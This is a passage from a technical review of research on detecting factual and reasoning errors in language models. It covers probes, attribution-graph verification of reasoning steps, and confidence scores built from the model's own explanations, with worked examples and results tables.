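- An unassociated error is a wrong answer that depends on it only weakly.

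To sort the errors, Cheang and colleagues relied on earlier research into how models recall facts. The early layers gather information about the subject at the tokens of its name. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers extract the answer from it. Blocking the attention cuts the answer off from the subject. The labelling works as follows:

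1. Record the model's probabilities for the next token.
2. Block attention to the subject's name and record the probabilities again.
3. Measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
4. Take the average divergence for right answers as the threshold. A wrong answer above it is an associated error, and any other wrong answer is unassociated.

For two sets of probabilities P and Q with the average M = (P + Q)/2, the divergence is

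JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the possible tokens. It is 0 if P and Q are identical and, with this logarithm, 1 if they have no token in common. Suppose blocking attention to "Barack Obama" cuts the probability of "Chicago" from 80% to 10%. Treating all other tokens as one, the divergence is 0.40. If blocking "Brenda Johnston" cuts the probability of "Portland" only from 20% to 15%, it is 0.003.

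The experiments did not use cities. They asked two models for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, because these questions have a single answer that is hard to guess from the form of the name. The two models had similar results:

| Category | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 3,506 (29%) | 3,354 (27%) |
| Associated errors | 1,406 (11%) | 1,284 (10%) |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 (60%) | 7,655 (62%) |

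Most errors were therefore of the kind that a sign of missing knowledge might catch. About one in six was not.

### How well detectors find each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues trained several probes to separate right answers from one kind of error at a time, with 1,000 examples of each. One probe used the activations at the last token, from which the model produces its answer. Another used the attention from that token to the subject's name. They also tested the probability of the answer and the agreement between five repeated answers, which can both be measured without access to the model's internals. The table gives the AUROC against right answers.

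| Signal | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token activations | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Agreement between answers | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every signal detected unassociated errors well and associated errors poorly. Answer probability was no better than chance at detecting associated errors, so LLaMA gave its false associations about as much probability as its true ones.

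A single overall score would hide this difference. In the LLaMA data, 16% of the errors are associated, so the AUROC of answer probability for all errors together would be about 0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86 = 0.80. A developer who saw only that figure would not learn that answer probability is no better than chance at detecting associated errors. Cheang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two kinds of error separately.

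They conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether the answer is true. The known-entity features fit this description, since they would presumably be active for Obama whether the question is about his work or his birthplace.

### How much of the result the labels build in

Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors using attention to the subject, so the attention probe was bound to separate unassociated errors from right answers. Answer probability has a milder form of the same problem. Blocking the subject can change the output a lot when the model puts most of its probability on one name, but usually changes it less when the probability is already spread over many names. The sorting therefore tends to place confident errors in the associated group, which may explain part of the 0.49. The threshold is also strict, because an associated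 error has to depend on the subject more than the average right answer does.

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge the overlap between the labels and the attention results, and offer checks that do not use attention in the same way:

- They corrupted the activations at the subject's name, and separately those at the last token. The same layers mattered for right answers and associated errors, and corrupting them had much less effect on unassociated errors.
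- They measured the length of the list of activations at the subject's name. It was about the same for right answers and associated errors, but about 5% shorter for unassociated errors in LLaMA's middle layers.
- They compared last-token activations within each category. In layer 25 of LLaMA, the average similarity was about 0.2 for both right answers and associated errors and 0.5 for unassociated errors, where 1 means the same direction.
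- They measured how clearly the categories form separate clusters, on a scale from −1 to 1. Unassociated errors and right answers scored 0.40, while associated errors and right answers scored 0.00.

These checks make it unlikely that the similarity is limited to attention. However, the groups they compare were sorted by attention, and errors chosen because they resemble correct answers in one way will probably resemble them in others.

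The probe on last-token activations provides better evidence. It was trained on 1,000 associated errors and 1,000 right answers and could use any difference in the activations it read, but it reached only 0.69 on LLaMA. However the group of associated errors came about, it contains more than a thousand wrong answers that this probe barely separates from right ones. Still, 0.69 is clearly above chance (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), so the associated errors and right answers do not overlap completely.

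Other probes may do better. Obeso and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on trivia, which leaves little room for undetectable errors. If a share q of the wrong answers were associated errors, which the probe detected with an AUROC of 0.69, and it ranked all other errors perfectly, its overall AUROC would be 1 − 0.31q, so a score of 0.98 would mean q was only about 6%. Either trivia questions rarely produce associated errors, or a probe that reads the answer itself in a 70-billion-parameter model can detect more of them than Cheang and colleagues' probes could.

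The evidence for the three categories comes from two small models given one-line prompts about four kinds of fact. It doesn't cover long answers, models that reason before they answer, or asking a model to state its confidence.

### Errors about well-known people

Cheang and colleagues used monthly views of Wikipedia pages to estimate how often a person appears in training text, and divided the people into three groups by popularity. For LLaMA, the least and most popular groups were very different:

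| | Least popular | Most popular |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |

A model needs to have learned something about a person before it can have a misleading association, so associated errors are mostly about well-known people. They rise from about 1% of errors about the least popular people to 29% of errors about the most popular, though unassociated errors are still the majority there. People probably ask more often about well-known people, so users may see associated errors more often than the overall counts suggest.

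An earlier result seems to point the other way. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) asked models whether sentences contained misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 22% of the false sentences when it answered immediately and 58% when it first checked each part of the sentence in writing. With written checking, it caught more errors when the subject was more popular (a rank correlation of 0.57).

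However, those errors were planted. The model had rewritten a true sentence on instruction, for instance by changing "Scotland" to "Ireland". When asked to fill in the missing word afresh, it produced the same false word only 3% of the time. More knowledge of a subject helps a model detect a falsehood it would not normally produce. But a model produces an associated error because of what it has learned about the subject, so asking it to check may bring up the same association again.

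### Training a model to decline

Developers often train models to decline questions they would get wrong. If a model's internal activity is similar for associated errors and right answers, it should be hard to train the model to decline questions that lead to these errors while still answering those it gets right. Cheang and colleagues trained one copy of LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. They trained another copy the same way, using questions that had led to associated errors.

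The first copy declined 82% of new questions of the kind it had learned to decline, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions the original model had answered correctly, about the same rate as for associated errors. The second copy declined only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors, and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones.

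The training was only one pass through 2,000 examples, so more training might raise the 33%. But the same amount taught the first copy to decline most unassociated errors.

The result also suggests that the refusal mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku should prevent invented answers about unfamiliar people, such as Michael Batkin, but not false answers about familiar ones, such as Obama. The model refuses by default, but recognising a name suppresses the refusal.

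### Whether any difference remains

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from controlled experiments on misleading correlations in training data. Models often made the resulting errors with high confidence, and detectors based on confidence or on internal states missed them. The errors persisted in larger models and after refusal training.

Some detectors avoid this difficulty by having a narrower aim. *D-Score* (2026) looks for patterns in a model's hidden states that accompany unsupported claims in which the model itself has low internal belief. The misinformed model's answer of "Sydney" falls outside that definition, because nothing in the model lowers its belief in that answer.

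Other detectors may score well because they catch failures that are easier to find than false facts. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested several measures computed from hidden states and attention. Two of them detected irrelevant answers with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.96. For the most serious factual errors, the best measure reached 0.92 in mathematics, but only 0.75 in history and 0.65 in counting.

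Some evidence suggests that right and wrong recall also differ in ways that these measures miss. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the modules that retrieve facts were still active when a model answered search questions wrongly, which agrees with Cheang and colleagues. But the links between some of these modules were much weaker than in right answers. A true answer may need several kinds of recall to work together, while a false one needs only a single strong association. An average difference like this can be highly statistically significant even if most right and wrong answers overlap, so researchers would still need to test whether it can detect individual wrong answers.

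*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai et al., 2026) gives a more developed answer. It studies questions where the model has the necessary facts but a misleading association leads it to choose wrongly. In the paper's example, the model is asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. Records and was not associated with the act All-Stars. The second clue rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him anyway, possibly because it associates the label more strongly with him than with Stewart.

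To test whether frequency in training creates such associations, researchers invented 50 pairs of people and trained models further on facts about them. The two people in each pair shared certain facts, but the training data stated those facts more often about one of them. The more unequal the exposure, the more the models preferred the person they had seen more often with that fact. The size of this effect differed greatly between models, with the preference growing from 0.01 to 0.56 in a Ministral model but only from 0.002 to 0.064 in a Llama model.

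The strength of an association did not indicate whether an answer was right. Tong and colleagues neutralised one phrase at a time in questions about scientists and measured how far the model's preference between the two candidates moved. The average shift was 0.45 for wrong answers and 0.50 for right ones. Phrases conflicted slightly more often in wrong answers, where 19% of pairs pushed towards opposite candidates, compared with 14% in right answers.

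Their detector therefore removes the most influential phrase and checks how the model's response changes. If the phrase was misleading, the model often switches to the other candidate, because the remaining clues favour it. If the phrase was good evidence, the model tends to become undecided. On questions where a separate check had shown that the model had the facts, the detector separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.91. Jha and colleagues' confidence measure also removes influential evidence, but it counts any change of answer as a bad sign, whereas this detector uses the direction of the change.

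The 0.91 result shows that a detector can catch some errors caused by learned associations without outside information, provided it alters the question instead of only reading the model's state. But the method needs two candidate answers and a question with several clues. "Barack Obama was born in the city of" has only one clue about the person, his name, and removing it leaves the model with nothing to recall. The method also doesn't suit a model that has learned a falsehood, because removing a phrase can't uncover a right answer that the model doesn't have. For those errors, Tong and colleagues recommend checking the answer against outside evidence.

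## Finding reasoning errors in the graph of a computation

A model can recall a false fact by the same internal process as a true one. Mistakes in reasoning might be easier to detect, because a model that multiplies where it should add performs a different computation. The most detailed explanation of a computation is an attribution graph, the kind of map that Lindsey and colleagues drew for questions about familiar names. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues tested whether a program can recognise a wrong step from the step's attribution graph in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026).

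### How the method works

Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), checks the written steps by which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, solves a problem. It has four stages:

1. Replace the parts of the model that are hard to interpret with transcoders.
2. Build an attribution graph for each step.
3. Summarise the graph in a fixed list of numbers.
4. Train a classifier on these numbers, using steps labelled right or wrong.

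Each of the model's 32 layers contains attention heads and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). A recognisable feature is usually spread over very many neurons, which makes it hard to follow through the block. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, address this with transcoders, wider networks that imitate an MLP but have only a few active units at a time. In CRV, a transcoder receives a list x of 4,096 numbers and computes

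f = TopK(ReLU(W₁x + b₁))

output = W₂f + b₂

where training sets the weights W and constants b. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and TopK keeps the 128 largest of 131,072 features and sets the rest to zero. The sparse autoencoders of the previous section describe a model's activations at one point. A transcoder imitates a step of the computation, so researchers can trace how features before it influence features after it.

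The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens. A link's weight is the activation of its source multiplied by the effect each unit of that activation has on the target. If a feature for a multiplication sign has an activation of 2, and each unit adds 0.3 to the input of a "multiply next" feature, the link has a weight of 0.6. The calculation holds the attention weights fixed, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one number rather than another. CRV then keeps only the nodes and links that account for most of the influence on the output, for example 80%.

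The numbers that summarise the graph fall into three groups:

- Overall statistics include the number of active features, the probability of the likeliest next token, and the entropy of the model's output probabilities.
- Node statistics describe how active and influential the features are, and in which layers they occur.
- Shape statistics describe the links, including how far a few hubs dominate and how short the path is from input to output. One of them is density, the share of possible links that exist. A graph with 5 nodes and 6 links has a density of 6 / (5 × 4) = 0.3.

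### Results on three tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on Boolean expressions such as "True and (False or True)", on arithmetic expressions, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. A larger Llama model labelled the steps. For the Boolean and arithmetic expressions, a program also checked the steps, and the researchers kept only those on which the model and the program agreed. They also discarded everything after the first wrong step, since a later calculation can be done correctly but start from a wrong number.

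| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | CRV's AUROC | Best rival's AUROC | CRV's false-alarm rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 | 37% |
| School maths | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 | 80% |

CRV had the highest AUROC on every task. The Boolean result is the least certain, because the test set contained only about 50 wrong steps.

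The best alternatives to CRV were simple scores computed from the model's output, which need no labelled examples. CRV learned from labelled steps, so other trained detectors would be a fairer comparison. Zhao and colleagues included two probes on the model's activations, but these scored only 0.53 to 0.56, which is surprisingly low given how well probes did in several of the studies described earlier. On two of the three tasks, the probes did best with the embedding layer, where the model has hardly begun to process the text. CRV's large lead over the probes may therefore be partly because the probes were weak.

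### How many alarms would be false

The false-alarm rates in the table apply when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of wrong steps. They give the share of right steps that CRV would also flag. Since right steps are far more common, even a moderate rate produces many false alarms. In 1,000 steps with the same share of errors as the datasets, the numbers would be:

| | Arithmetic | School maths |
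|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 12 | 66 |
| Wrong steps flagged | 11 | 63 |
| Right steps flagged | 366 | 744 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 97% | 92% |

Someone checking the arithmetic steps flagged as wrong would find about 32 right steps for every wrong one, despite the AUROC of 0.925. The real ratio may be somewhat better, because wrong steps were discarded for disputed labels more often than right ones.

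A higher threshold would miss more errors but raise fewer false alarms. Averaged over all levels of detection, about 29% of the flagged arithmetic steps and 14% of the flagged school maths steps were wrong. These rates are well above the 1.2% and 6.6% expected from flagging steps at random, but most alarms would still be false.

CRV's graphs can suggest that a step is right more reliably than they can show that a step is wrong. Set to catch 95% of wrong steps, CRV would leave about 622 arithmetic steps unflagged, and on average fewer than one of them would be wrong. In school maths it would leave only about 194 unflagged, of which about three would be wrong. This fits a plot in which the wrong steps lie within the wider range of the right ones, leaving a region that contains only right steps.

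### What the classifier relies on

Because CRV's inputs include the model's output probability and entropy, some of its success could come from ordinary confidence. Zhao and colleagues removed one group of numbers at a time on the arithmetic task:

| Group removed | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 37% |
| Overall statistics, including probability and entropy | 0.896 | 45% |
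| Node statistics | 0.883 | 49% |
| Shape statistics | 0.909 | 39% |

Removing the group of features that includes probability, entropy and the number of active features lowered CRV's score from 0.925 to 0.896, which is still much better than the best rival's 0.765. The graph therefore contains information about errors that probability and entropy do not. The drop can't be attributed entirely to confidence, because the number of active features was removed too.

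The shape of the graph, meaning how its features were linked, helped the classifier least. The features' activity, influence and location helped more. These groups of measurements overlap, however, so removing one may understate its importance if the others contain some of the same information.

CRV draws the graph at the last token of a step, after the model has written the result. Some of the signal may therefore be the model's reaction to a wrong number in the text rather than a trace of the computation that produced it. Drawing the graph just before the step lowered the AUROC to 0.860 on arithmetic and 0.687 on Boolean logic, but left it unchanged on school maths, so some of the signal is evidently present before the model writes the mistake.

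### Each task has its own signs of error

A general sign of faulty reasoning should work on tasks the classifier wasn't trained on. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test data.

| Test task | Best rival | Trained on Boolean logic | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on school maths | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.588 | 0.759 | 0.616 | 0.458 | 0.652 |
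| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.696 | 0.925 | 0.551 | 0.905 |
| School maths | 0.626 | 0.444 | 0.570 | 0.702 | 0.706 |

The classifier trained on arithmetic reached only 0.570 on school maths, even though those problems also require arithmetic. The best competing method did better without any training. The classifier trained on Boolean logic did worse than guessing on school maths, so some of the patterns it had learned were misleading for those problems.

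Training one classifier on all three tasks solved most of the problem for arithmetic and school maths, but on Boolean logic the combined classifier performed much worse than the specialised one. This approach also requires labelled mistakes from every kind of task. Zhao and colleagues conclude that signs of error are highly specific to the task. Ye and Durrett's results with their error predictor suggested the same for different kinds of questions.

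### Repairing a calculation

The researchers also tried to correct mistakes by changing individual features. In one case the model had to evaluate 7*((5+9)+7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the last 7, giving 105. The right answer is 7 × 21 = 147. CRV flagged the multiplication step, and the graph for that step contained a very active feature in the last layer that was strongly associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero and reran the step, the model added 14 and 7 and then reached 147.

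The repair is causal evidence that the mistake on this problem depended on the multiplication feature, which a correlation could not provide. It does not show why the feature was active too early. An earlier layer may have processed the brackets incorrectly, with the last-layer feature only passing the resulting signal to multiply on to the output. Blocking that feature could then prevent the wrong step without correcting the earlier error. The intervention also changed only one feature, so it provides little evidence about whether a graph's density or hubs help cause errors.

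In a second case, the model evaluated −(5+(4*9)) as −42 because it subtracted 41 from −1. Strengthening a multiplication feature led it to multiply 41 by −1 instead, which gave the right answer of −41. This repair needed more multiplication, whereas the first needed less, and the researchers knew the right answers when they chose each repair. A stronger test would apply a fixed rule to many flagged steps, count how many it repaired and how many right steps it spoiled, and compare those counts with the counts from changing other equally active features.

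### Whether the graph shows the real computation

A transcoder can imitate a block's output without working in the same way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a model that turns each number in a list into its absolute value, handling every number separately. When one list appeared repeatedly in the training data, the transcoder developed a feature that recognised the entire list and reproduced it. The original model had no such feature. An extra training penalty removed the feature in this example, though Olah describes the work as very preliminary.

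*Circuit Tracing* introduced Anthropic's version of attribution graphs. It uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute directly to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that these transcoders can represent a computation with several successive steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts. CRV trains a separate transcoder for each layer, which limits this problem but not the one that Olah describes.

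An unfaithful graph, like an unfaithful attribution, might still help a classifier, but CRV is mainly meant to explain mistakes. Zhao and colleagues consider the method too computationally demanding to be a practical checker. They trained the transcoders on ten billion tokens of text with 32 high-end processors, and each step checked needs its own graph. They present CRV as a scientific tool and note that they tested only one model.

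### Follow-up studies in 2026

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, applied the same approach to individual lines of code written by Google's Gemma 2 2B. The AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.68 for Java and 0.72 for C++, while the best competing methods, none of which were trained on labelled code, scored between 0.51 and 0.59. If set to catch 95% of incorrect lines, the method would also falsely flag 78% to 81% of correct ones.

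Classifiers trained on one language and tested on another scored only 0.53 to 0.62, which hardly supports the claim by He and colleagues that errors share universal patterns across languages. In their plots, correct lines of code fell within the wider range of the incorrect ones, the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues had found for mathematics. In the study's one repair, switching off a single feature corrected a faulty line in a binary search program.

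*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on the shape of the graph. It compares 500 right and 500 wrong answers on each of three datasets, where the questions were answered from retrieved documents. Right answers had graphs with longer paths and more links, while in wrong answers the influence was concentrated in a few nodes. CME, the training method described earlier, rests on the opposite assumption, that concentrated attributions are a sign of a right answer.

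A classifier trained on these graphs was on average 11.5% more accurate than asking the model whether its answer was right. Asking the model was the only baseline, and it involved no training on labelled answers, so the result doesn't show that the graphs are more informative than a probe or even the length of the answer.

Guo, Lin and colleagues also tested an intervention on 667 questions whose documents included irrelevant passages. In their graphs, when the model answered wrongly, it seemed to give too little weight to the question and rely too early on the documents. In the early layers, they therefore increased attention between the words of the question and reduced attention to the documents. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the answer being written. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or by about 34 questions. This is broader evidence than a single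 repaired calculation, because the same rule was applied to every question. But they had identified the pattern on a set of the same size and design, apparently the same 667 questions, so the intervention still needs testing on new ones.

### Graphs of the written reasoning

An alternative that takes less computation is to graph the reasoning a model writes, linking steps that depend on each other. This requires no access to the model's internals, but it describes only the text, not the computation behind it. In *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used such graphs to predict whether a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's final answers were right. Their predictions were 75.4% accurate on average, compared with 69.8% for predictions based only on the length of the reasoning. Length is therefore an important comparison for any detector based on a graph's size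 or shape.

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) used a richer graph that also shows where separate lines of reasoning merge. On difficult science questions, predictions from this graph of whether the final answer was right were 65% to 71% accurate, depending on the model. But a classifier trained to find individual false steps recognised only 8% of them. A false step can occupy the same place in an argument as a true one because, as Banfi and colleagues explain, its error is usually in its content, whereas a redundant step is visible from its relation to other steps.

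## Explanations the model writes itself

A user can also ask a language model to explain its answer in words, which requires no access to the model's internals and no labelled errors. Li, Hu and Chen's intuition about attributions suggests, by analogy, that a model that knows the answer should give good reasons for it and poor reasons for the others.

### Stable explanations

Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, turn this idea into a confidence score for multiple-choice questions:

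1. Ask the model to explain its reasoning and then answer. Repeat this several times with some randomness, keeping the explanations and discarding the answers.
2. Show the model the question with one explanation and ask whether the explanation is correct, given the question. The probability of "true" is the explanation's weight.
3. Give the model the question again, with the explanation as an argument to consider, and record the probability of each answer.
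4. Average these probabilities over all the explanations, using the weights.

In symbols, with q for the question, eₙ for an explanation and ρₙ for its weight, the confidence in answer a is

p̂(a) = Σₙ (ρₙ / Σₘ ρₘ) × p(a | q, eₙ)

Suppose the question is whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, and the model writes three explanations:

| Explanation | Weight | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
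| Canberra was built as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne | 0.9 | 95% | 5% |
| The federal parliament sits in Canberra | 0.8 | 90% | 10% |
| Sydney is the largest city, so it must be the capital | 0.3 | 10% | 90% |

The weights add up to 2.0, so the confidence in Canberra is (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.10) / 2.0 = 0.80. A plain average would give 0.65. The weights reduce the influence of the third explanation, which supports its answer strongly but with a bad argument. Becker and Soatto also want to exclude explanations such as "the answer is always (a)", which are decisive but worthless on other questions.

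However, the same model supplies the explanations, the weights and the answer probabilities. A misinformed model could write three explanations supporting the answer Sydney, judge all of them correct and end up with 95% confidence.

Becker and Soatto tested the method on five datasets, using five explanations per question. The datasets were CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA (medical exams), and the law and physics parts of MMLU, a large set of exam questions. They compared the method with four simpler scores. The table gives averages over the datasets.

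| Confidence score | GPT-3.5 AUROC | GPT-3.5 ECE | GPT-4 AUROC | GPT-4 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.671 | 0.144 |
| Stated for several guesses | 0.619 | 0.162 | 0.731 | 0.139 |
| Answer probability | 0.742 | 0.304 | 0.797 | 0.144 |
| Agreement between five reasoned answers | 0.789 | 0.150 | 0.801 | 0.137 |
| Stable explanations | 0.800 | 0.189 | 0.859 | 0.139 |

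Stable explanations separated right from wrong answers best on average, but the gain over simple agreement was only 0.011 for GPT-3.5. It was 0.058 for GPT-4, though that test used only 100 questions per dataset. GPT-4 normally got 92% of the physics questions right, which leaves about eight wrong answers to detect. Calibration was no better than with simple agreement for either model. The method is also slower, since each explanation takes three runs of the model, for a total of 15 per question, compared with five for simple agreement.

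The weights contributed less than one would expect from the method's description. Becker and Soatto tested each part separately on GPT-3.5. Averaged over the datasets, the AUROC was 0.811 for the full method and 0.805 when every explanation counted equally. When they kept the weights but counted only the answer that followed each explanation, the AUROC was 0.767, lower than for simple agreement. Most of the benefit therefore came from recording how strongly each explanation moved the model towards an answer, and little came from judging the explanation's quality.

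Stable explanations combine three signals that other researchers have studied separately: whether explanations agree, how good each one is, and how confident the model is after explaining. These signals can conflict.

### Agreement between explanations

A model can give the same answer every time for incompatible reasons. It might name Canberra as Australia's capital once because the city was a compromise and once because it is supposedly the country's largest. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore measures agreement between answers first, and then agreement between only the explanations for the most common answer. It splits each explanation into single claims and compares them using a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. This can recognise contradictory claims that a measure of similar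 wording would treat as close.

The largest recent comparison, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), suggests that agreement between explanations is not a very good sign of a right answer. Wang and Zhang tested 24 ways of estimating confidence from a model's text alone. They used newer models than Becker and Soatto, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, but did not test stable explanations. One method compares two explanations and calculates the share of their steps that have a match in the other explanation. If one explanation has three steps, two of them matched, and the other has two steps, both matched, the score is (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8.

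On open-ended questions, the methods that compare explanations were relatively weak. Wang and Zhang suspect that matching steps is too strict, because two sound explanations can reach the same answer through different steps. Eleven methods that compare only the answers had average AUROCs between 0.756 and 0.783. Among methods that ask the model to state its confidence, the best had it list several candidate answers and divide 100% between them. This reached 0.771 with one attempt and 0.825 when the researchers combined five.

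Like agreement between answers, agreement between explanations also misses the misinformed model, which may give the same bad reason for "Sydney" every time.

### The quality of one explanation

An explanation's quality can be measured without comparing it to other explanations, for example by checking whether each step follows from the ones before it. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) does this while allowing for doubtful steps. If the earlier text supports a step with a probability of 60%, the method includes that step in the premises for later steps in about 60% of its samples. A step's score is its average support over the samples, so a conclusion that depends on a doubtful step gets a lower score.

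Such a check can find a gap in an argument, but it can miss a false premise. The argument "The capital is always the largest city, and Sydney is the largest city, so Sydney is the capital" is valid, and rejecting it requires knowing that the first statement is false.

Another approach judges an explanation by its effect on the answer. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, trained models to explain whether an internet meme is hateful before classifying it. They measured how undecided the model remained after its explanation e by the entropy of its decision:

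H = −Σ p(d | e, x) × log p(d | e, x)

where x is the meme and the sum runs over the possible decisions d. With natural logarithms, a model that is 95% sure after explaining has an entropy of 0.20, and one that is 60% sure has an entropy of 0.67.

Low entropy shows only that the explanation led to a clear decision, which may be wrong, so Mei and colleagues combined the entropy with the correct labels during training. They rewarded correct decisions more when the model was decisive and penalised decisive errors. A wrong decision still earned a reward if the model remained very uncertain.

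The resulting system improved classification F1 by up to 15% over a standard version of the same kind of training. It also included an initial stage based on moderation rules and an ordering of tasks by difficulty, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the entropy reward. When the model classifies a new meme, there is no label to distinguish a decisive right answer from a decisive wrong one, so the entropy contains essentially the same information as the model's confidence after explaining.

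### Confidence after explaining

Writing an explanation can change a model's confidence in its answer. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured this confidence as the probability a model assigned to the option it chose. Seven models answered more than 15,000 MMLU questions, once directly and once after at least three steps of reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy, but it also raised the probability for both right and wrong answers, and in all seven models the rise was larger for wrong answers.

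The table gives the expected calibration error for four of the models. The last two columns cover only questions where a model chose the same option both times.

| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, reasoned | Same answer, direct | Same answer, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
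| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Across all questions, reasoning made calibration worse for five of the seven models and better for the two GPT models. On questions where a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, calibration got worse for all seven. Accuracy on those questions was the same, so calibration got worse because reasoning made the models more confident.

Fu, Conde and colleagues suggest this happens because a model predicts each piece of text from everything before it, including its own reasoning. Once it has written an argument for option (b), "b" becomes the likely next word, even if the argument is unsound. In one of their examples, the reasoning was muddled and offered no useful support for the right option, but the model's confidence in that option still rose by about 10 percentage points.

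*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows an extreme version of the effect. The researchers asked a model that reads both images and text to reason and answer repeatedly, with all its earlier reasoning and answers in its context. After one round, the model's probability for its answer was close to 100%, but its accuracy had not improved.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found the opposite for longer reasoning. They compared six reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with ordinary versions of the same models on six datasets. Each model stated its confidence as one of ten levels. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

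The improvement appeared even when the model got fewer questions right. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was less accurate than the ordinary version (57% compared with 64%), but it had a lower calibration error (0.209 compared with 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 compared with 0.643).

To find out which part of the reasoning helped, Yoon and colleagues edited the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model and asked it for its answer and confidence again. These are the results on trivia questions:

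| Reasoning the model received | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and changes of direction | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives left a one-sided case for the final answer, and calibration was then about as poor as with no reasoning. This may explain much of the conflict with Fu, Conde and colleagues, whose models probably wrote short, one-sided explanations. Such explanations only add support for the answer they defend, whereas considering other answers can reveal that one of them is nearly as good. The kind of reasoning may not account for the whole difference, because one study measured confidence by the probability of the chosen option and the other by what the model stated.

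Length alone doesn't explain the benefit. When Yoon and colleagues made the models keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports that longer reasoning made calibration worse. In that study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted how confident experts were in scientific statements. On climate statements, it overestimated their confidence by 6% with no reasoning and by 21.3% when allowed up to 384 tokens of reasoning. On a second dataset, the overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6%. However, this task differs from judging confidence in one's own answer.

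Extra reasoning can also produce false support for a guess. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, that moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. In such cases, the model recalled or invented details that fitted its first guess, making the guess seem better supported. Someone reading the reasoning would see growing confidence but no sign that the evidence was invented.

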